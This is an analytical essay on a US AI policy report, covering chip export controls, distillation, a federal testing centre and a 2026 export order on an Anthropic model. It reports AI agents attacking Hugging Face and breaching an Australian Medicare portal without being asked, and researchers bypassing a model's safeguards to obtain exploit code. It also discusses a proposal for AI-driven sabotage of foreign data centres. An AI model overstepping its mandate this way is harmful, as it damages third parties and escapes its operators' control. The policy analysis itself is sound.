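BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Whitaker writes that the rules "have successfully prevented" such exports, and his endnote names Nvidia's A800, H100 and H200. The A800 is an awkward example because Nvidia designed it to comply with the first version of the rules and sold it legally to China until the second version covered it.

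Smuggling is stronger evidence against him. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The controls probably still reduced the number of chips reaching China, since smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio is consistent with this, but American companies' enormous spending would have produced a large gap even without the controls.

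The same month, Trump decided to license Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 was one of three chips that Whitaker had named as a success of the policy. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Whitaker makes a similar argument about cloud computing, which the Chinese company iFlytek had used to train models on rented American chips. He wanted BIS to have the power to stop such rentals but not to use it yet, because customers who rent are easier to watch and remain dependent. The argument is weaker for chip sales, since a buyer keeps the hardware even if relations worsen.

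### Copying through the front door

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It requires only access to the product, not stolen weights, secrets or chips. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Developers often use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. The dispute is over whether a rival may do it against the seller's terms, and how much of China's progress it explains.

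The second question is hard to settle from outside. Distillation would help explain how Chinese labs stay within months of American ones with far less computing power, but so would good research of their own. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it by distillation or theft, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. Whitaker's security standards would do little to prevent distillation, because the information leaves through ordinary sales. A company can check its customers' identities and watch for suspicious patterns of use, but it cannot stop all copying while it sells access to millions of people.

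### The podcast host's objections

Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Whitaker for the Center for AI Policy, doubted that any lead could last as the nuclear lead had. He argued that algorithms are ideas that people can share in conversation, that computing gets cheaper, and that methods such as distillation further lower the cost of a capable model. Whitaker conceded much of this but replied that the first country to develop AGI would have a temporary advantage, which it could use to set norms, permit civilian projects elsewhere and prohibit military ones.

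He proposed enforcing the prohibition through sabotage. AI agents could find ways into foreign data centres and disable them before they trained a frontier model, he said, possibly without any deaths, which would make sabotage easier to accept than a nuclear attack on a country building a bomb. He cited the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme but did not end it, and Iran, unlike China, had no comparable means of retaliating against the United States. China's data centres also run ordinary services, so an attack could harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A government that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its computers or strike first.

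Kraus also worried about the speed of change inside the leading country. If AI accelerates software, chip design and then technology in general, the leader might go through changes like those since 1800 in a few years, while others are still catching up. Whitaker agreed that rapid, destabilising developments worried him most. He hoped that the leader would invest early in vaccines, missile defence and protection against drones, and would use AGI to help existing armies and international courts. He called the resulting world "precarious". His answer makes the case for a lead depend on how the leader behaves.

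### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

In September 2026 the head of a leading lab urged developers to slow the improvement of their models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone having asked them to. Under his proposal, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead.

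If only American developers delayed their models by a year or two, Chinese models would reach the frontier first, because they lag by seven months on average. Amodei's plan would therefore work only if China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that a deal is possible but argues that China will refuse any that leaves it permanently in second place. That makes Whitaker's two uses of a lead hard to combine, because a leader that insists on dictating terms gives its rival little reason to agree to slow down.

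Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is franker about the drawback of leading. He admits that a company in front has more power to pull others towards safer practices, but that being in front also accelerates the whole field. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Instead he wants legislation that includes limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

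Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but thinks that Anthropic's strategy pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so it should not decide the pace.

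Amodei's conduct offers mixed evidence. Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone, but that step slows it down very little. He wants other companies and governments to act too on the slowdown itself. He has a reason that Whitaker's argument leaves out. The country holds the lead over China, but the companies that would have to slow down compete mainly with one another. A seven-month lead over Chinese labs gives Anthropic no spare time if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. The companies could use the national lead to slow down together only under an agreement among themselves or a law.

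Parrack argues that the United States could slow its AI research and still keep pace with China. He would cap the computing power that labs spend on research while letting them continue to deploy AI. He estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a 3.5-fold advantage makes a lab about 1.9 times as fast. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If four American labs each matched China separately, the ratio would still be 14. The calculation depends on chip controls holding and on labs protecting their models from theft. Parrack doubts that labs can yet protect them from a state, and he considers the time needed to improve security another reason to slow down.

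## Building a government able to test AI and act

A lead over China gives the United States time to deal with a dangerous model only if someone in government can recognise one. Whitaker therefore treats safety largely as a matter of state capacity. He wants officials who know what the strongest models can do and can act quickly if one turns out to be a weapon. Until then he wants few burdens on industry, so much of the work in his plan falls to the government, which has to hire, fund, test and write standards.

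### One model through the procedure

Suppose that an American developer trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold. The developer would have to test it, and so would the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute would write the criteria, and government would take part in the most sensitive tests. They would cover five risks:

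- the model could greatly increase a hostile actor's power to do harm;
- it could "survive and spread" on its own, for instance by copying itself to other computers;
- it could persuade people better than any human can;
- it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- it could significantly assist military operations.

Testers would also need to know what the model does once a user has tricked it or stripped out its safeguards.

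If the results show that the model is a significant military asset, BIS, the export-control office, would restrict its sale abroad. Whitaker explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast that the developer could then not sell the weights to a hostile government or let it use the model over the internet. Staff could not publish the methods behind the model or go to work for a company tied to such a government. If the results show little risk, they would count as evidence for raising the threshold.

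Some dangerous models fit neither outcome. Export control suits a model that would help a foreign army, but it would not stop an American from using a model to make nerve gas, or stop a model from spreading by itself from a data centre in Ohio. For models that pose "major risks", Whitaker writes only that "further planning must be done" on how to deploy them safely. He does not say who decides, how long the developer must wait, or whether it may release the model in the meantime. Officials would learn what the model can do but have no clear power to stop its release at home.

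The fifth risk, help with military operations, also fits oddly on the list. The American armed forces want such help, and Whitaker urges them to adopt AI quickly, so a high score is as much a reason to buy the model as to restrict it.

### Money, staff and computing

Whitaker's proposals for building this capacity come with figures:

| Need | Position in 2024, by his account | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
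| Testing and standards | About $35 million for NIST; $65 million requested for AI work across the Commerce Department in 2025 | Funding to match the British AI Safety Institute, which he puts at about £100 million a year |
| Technical staff | Federal salaries of about $51,000 to $160,000, against a private-sector average of $200,000 | A special rate at least 30% above the federal scale |
| Computing for academic researchers | $30 million proposed for a pilot | At least $100 million, then $1 billion within two years if the pilot succeeds |

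The $35 million must be NIST's funding for AI alone, since the whole agency receives more than a billion dollars a year. The British figure looks too high. In November 2026 an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies roughly $80 million, or around £60 million, for the British institute. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million in initial funding for the taskforce that became the institute, so Whitaker may have mistaken a starting sum for an annual one. His complaint still holds, because an eightfold gap is wider than the one he described.

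A 30% supplement would raise the top salary to about $208,000, slightly above the private-sector average he cites. But federal law capped special rates at about $192,000 in 2024, so paying the full supplement at the top would have required an act of Congress. The leading labs also pay their researchers far more than the average AI engineer earns. Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy that higher salaries were necessary but "demonstrably insufficient", partly because applicants find government hiring opaque. He preferred fellowships that place experts in an office where they can be useful and teach them how government works.

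Whitaker would have the government fund research only where private investors have too little reason to fund it. His four subjects are ways for people to supervise systems they can't fully follow, research into why models give the answers they do, better evaluations, and stronger cybersecurity for labs. The academic computing programme would serve the same purpose. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the first instalment would have paid for about one such run for all of American academia. Researchers who study existing open-weight models need much less, so the same money would have funded much more of their work.

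### The testing institute since 2024

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. It has struggled to keep a director. According to ABC News, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director took over as acting head.

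The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because the reports are unpublished. Whitaker's plan has no safeguard against this, since he asks for a well-funded tester but never says it should be independent or publish its results.

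The centre still produces some work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests from the company Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Whitaker wanted the institute to cultivate outside testers of this kind. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding. A statute would make the centre harder for any administration to dissolve, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

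### Incidents that governments hear about late

Tests before release can't catch everything, so Whitaker wants to require reports when something goes wrong. He would have the institute and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, write the rules, with stricter ones for frontier models and for AI in sensitive areas such as policing and power grids. He models the requirement on a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack. That duty was not yet in force when he wrote, because CISA had only proposed the detailed rule.

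His examples were mild. A driverless taxi pulled away from the police, an airline's chatbot promised a refund the airline had not intended, and Microsoft's Bing told some users it loved them and threatened others. In 2026 the incidents became more serious. Besides the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as the trade publication Information Age reported that November.

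The delay supports Whitaker's case for a deadline, but his rule would have helped Australia only indirectly. It would require reports to American agencies, but not a warning to a foreign government whose systems an American company's AI agent has entered. A deadline also works only if the company notices what its agent has done.

Whitaker's definition of an incident is much broader than the rest of his programme. It covers the mere possibility of major harm, unintended autonomous action, and any deception of users. A chatbot that confidently invents an answer might count as an incident, and one popular product could then generate thousands of reports a day. Whitaker accepts that the definition needs more work. A rule limited to actual intrusions, escapes from a developer's control and serious harm would cover the events of 2026 without swamping the agency that reads the reports.

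### From scaling policies to the White House accord

By mid-2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a scaling policy, a commitment on what the company will do if a new model shows dangerous abilities. Whitaker values these policies partly because they let defence and intelligence officials plan around a company's likely response. Critics had pointed out that the policies did not define how much risk was acceptable or properly set out how to identify, treat and monitor it. Whitaker wants the institute to write a common standard so that the policies can be compared across the industry.

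In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Basu was less impressed and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

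The accord provides the common framework Whitaker wanted, but no government body to check it. In early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. On December 3 the White House set deadlines, Reuters reported. The companies must form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor can establish that a company followed its own procedure, but the government needs its own technical experts to determine whether that procedure would catch a model that helps build a weapon.

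### Powers held in reserve

Whitaker wanted BIS to have the power to stop foreign companies from renting American cloud computers, and authority over the distribution of models abroad, including the free release of weights. Export law did not clearly grant either power in 2024. BIS would have both powers but not use them until tests showed that a model had, or could easily acquire, powerful weapons capabilities.

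In his executive summary, Whitaker writes that the United States can keep its lead partly by "restricting the flow of advanced AI technology and models to adversarial countries". When an interviewer from City Journal put that to him in August 2024, he answered, "I don't quite advocate for that," and explained that he wanted BIS to have the power to impose such restrictions but certainly not to use it yet. His answer fits the body of the report, but a legislator who read only the summary would have thought he wanted restrictions at once.

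Whitaker wants government to have reserve powers before it needs them, because Congress can take years to pass a law, while a dangerous model could spread in days. The weakness is that an official who holds such a power also decides when the danger is great enough to use it. Whitaker has a sensible trigger, the test result, but he does not make it a legal condition for using the powers. Nor does he ask for published reasons, a time limit or a right of appeal.

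BIS soon used the cloud power. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule, effective within days, to stop restricted customers from remotely renting advanced chips in a third country that they cannot import (BIS (2026)). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, and no one has to show that the customer's model is dangerous.

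### The export controls of June 2026

The power over models had its first real test that summer. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

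The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. That is a good defence by Whitaker's own standard, which is what a model adds to the tools people already have, but the detailed results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

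Commerce let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised government testers earlier access to future models. The broadcaster DW cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to such commitments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, which the government had just treated as inadequate.

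In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global 2026). He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, but when members asked whether BIS had done its own, he pointed to CAISI. BIS was meanwhile asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The increase is almost eighteen times what the testing centre receives in a year.

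Whitaker proposed that the government test models first, then restrict sales to hostile powers if it found a military capability. In Fable 5's case, the US government and the British institute had helped test the safeguards before release, but the restriction came afterwards and was based on another company's report. It covered citizens of allied countries as well as hostile ones, and it locked out foreign researchers, on whom Whitaker had said the labs depend. The episode also gave the government a power his procedure lacked, because a company that can't tell foreigners from Americans has to shut out both. An export order can therefore cut off everyone's access to a model that runs on its developer's computers.

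The order's legality is doubtful. The legal site Just Security notes that Commerce had regularly used such private letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein calls this the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model. He finds the authority plausible, most clearly for the model's weights, which ordinary users never receive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who sends a question and reads the reply sees neither weights nor source code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, but applied the ban to all foreigners. Whitaker was right that the authority was unclear, and Congress still had not settled it when the government acted two years later.

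The free-market think tank R Street concludes that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. That is persuasive for copied weights, but Anthropic's models were offline within hours. The better objection is the lack of standards. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a law.

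Without such a law, the government relies on a presidential order of June 2, 2026, under which developers may voluntarily show it a frontier model up to 30 days before release. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". That threat makes the arrangement hardly voluntary, and developers cannot tell in advance what result would trigger a letter.

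### The cost of preparing if AI stalls

Whitaker says preparation would place little burden on the industry, which is most plausible for measures that don't involve AI companies. To make a biological weapon, someone with an AI-designed recipe would probably still need a firm to synthesise the DNA. Whitaker would let such firms sell to the government, or to researchers it funds, only if they screen orders and check who their customers are. The White House had already adopted a similar condition for federally funded research in April 2024. The requirement wouldn't cover purchases made entirely with private money, but screening is useful against any would-be attacker, whether or not they use AI.

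If AI stalls, much of the rest would shrink by itself. Evaluators could test fewer models, and Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy that laxer security would be reasonable in that case. The public spending is small by federal standards. Reserve powers are different, because their main harm comes from false alarms. Fable 5's users lost access to it for nearly three weeks. In a stall, fewer alarms would be real, so a larger share of any orders issued under these powers would be mistakes.

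### Between the safety advocates and the accelerationists

Whitaker presents all this as a third way between AI safety advocates and accelerationists. He told City Journal that safety advocates had seen early how important AI would be but suffered from "myopia", because they focused on the risk of people losing control of it and neglected jobs and the balance of power. He said accelerationists underrated AI by expecting it to be about as important as the internet. He thought both groups paid too little attention to foreign policy.

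A safety advocate would probably answer that loss of control is the danger Whitaker's programme handles worst. He would test whether a model can survive and spread, but his main remedy is an export rule, and the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did not need to be exported to do so. The charge that safety advocates are myopic is also too sweeping, because Jakub Kraus, whose group campaigns on AI safety, pressed Whitaker at length on geopolitics.

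Accelerationists could concede that they underestimated AI and still reject the reserve powers. They would say that Whitaker asked for a power that officials would use only on strong evidence, and that officials used a similar one within three days of a product launch, because of a flaw that the product's maker says much weaker models shared. His best reply is that he wanted the testers in place first. Washington gave the enforcers their power while leaving the testing centre with $10 million and no permanent director.
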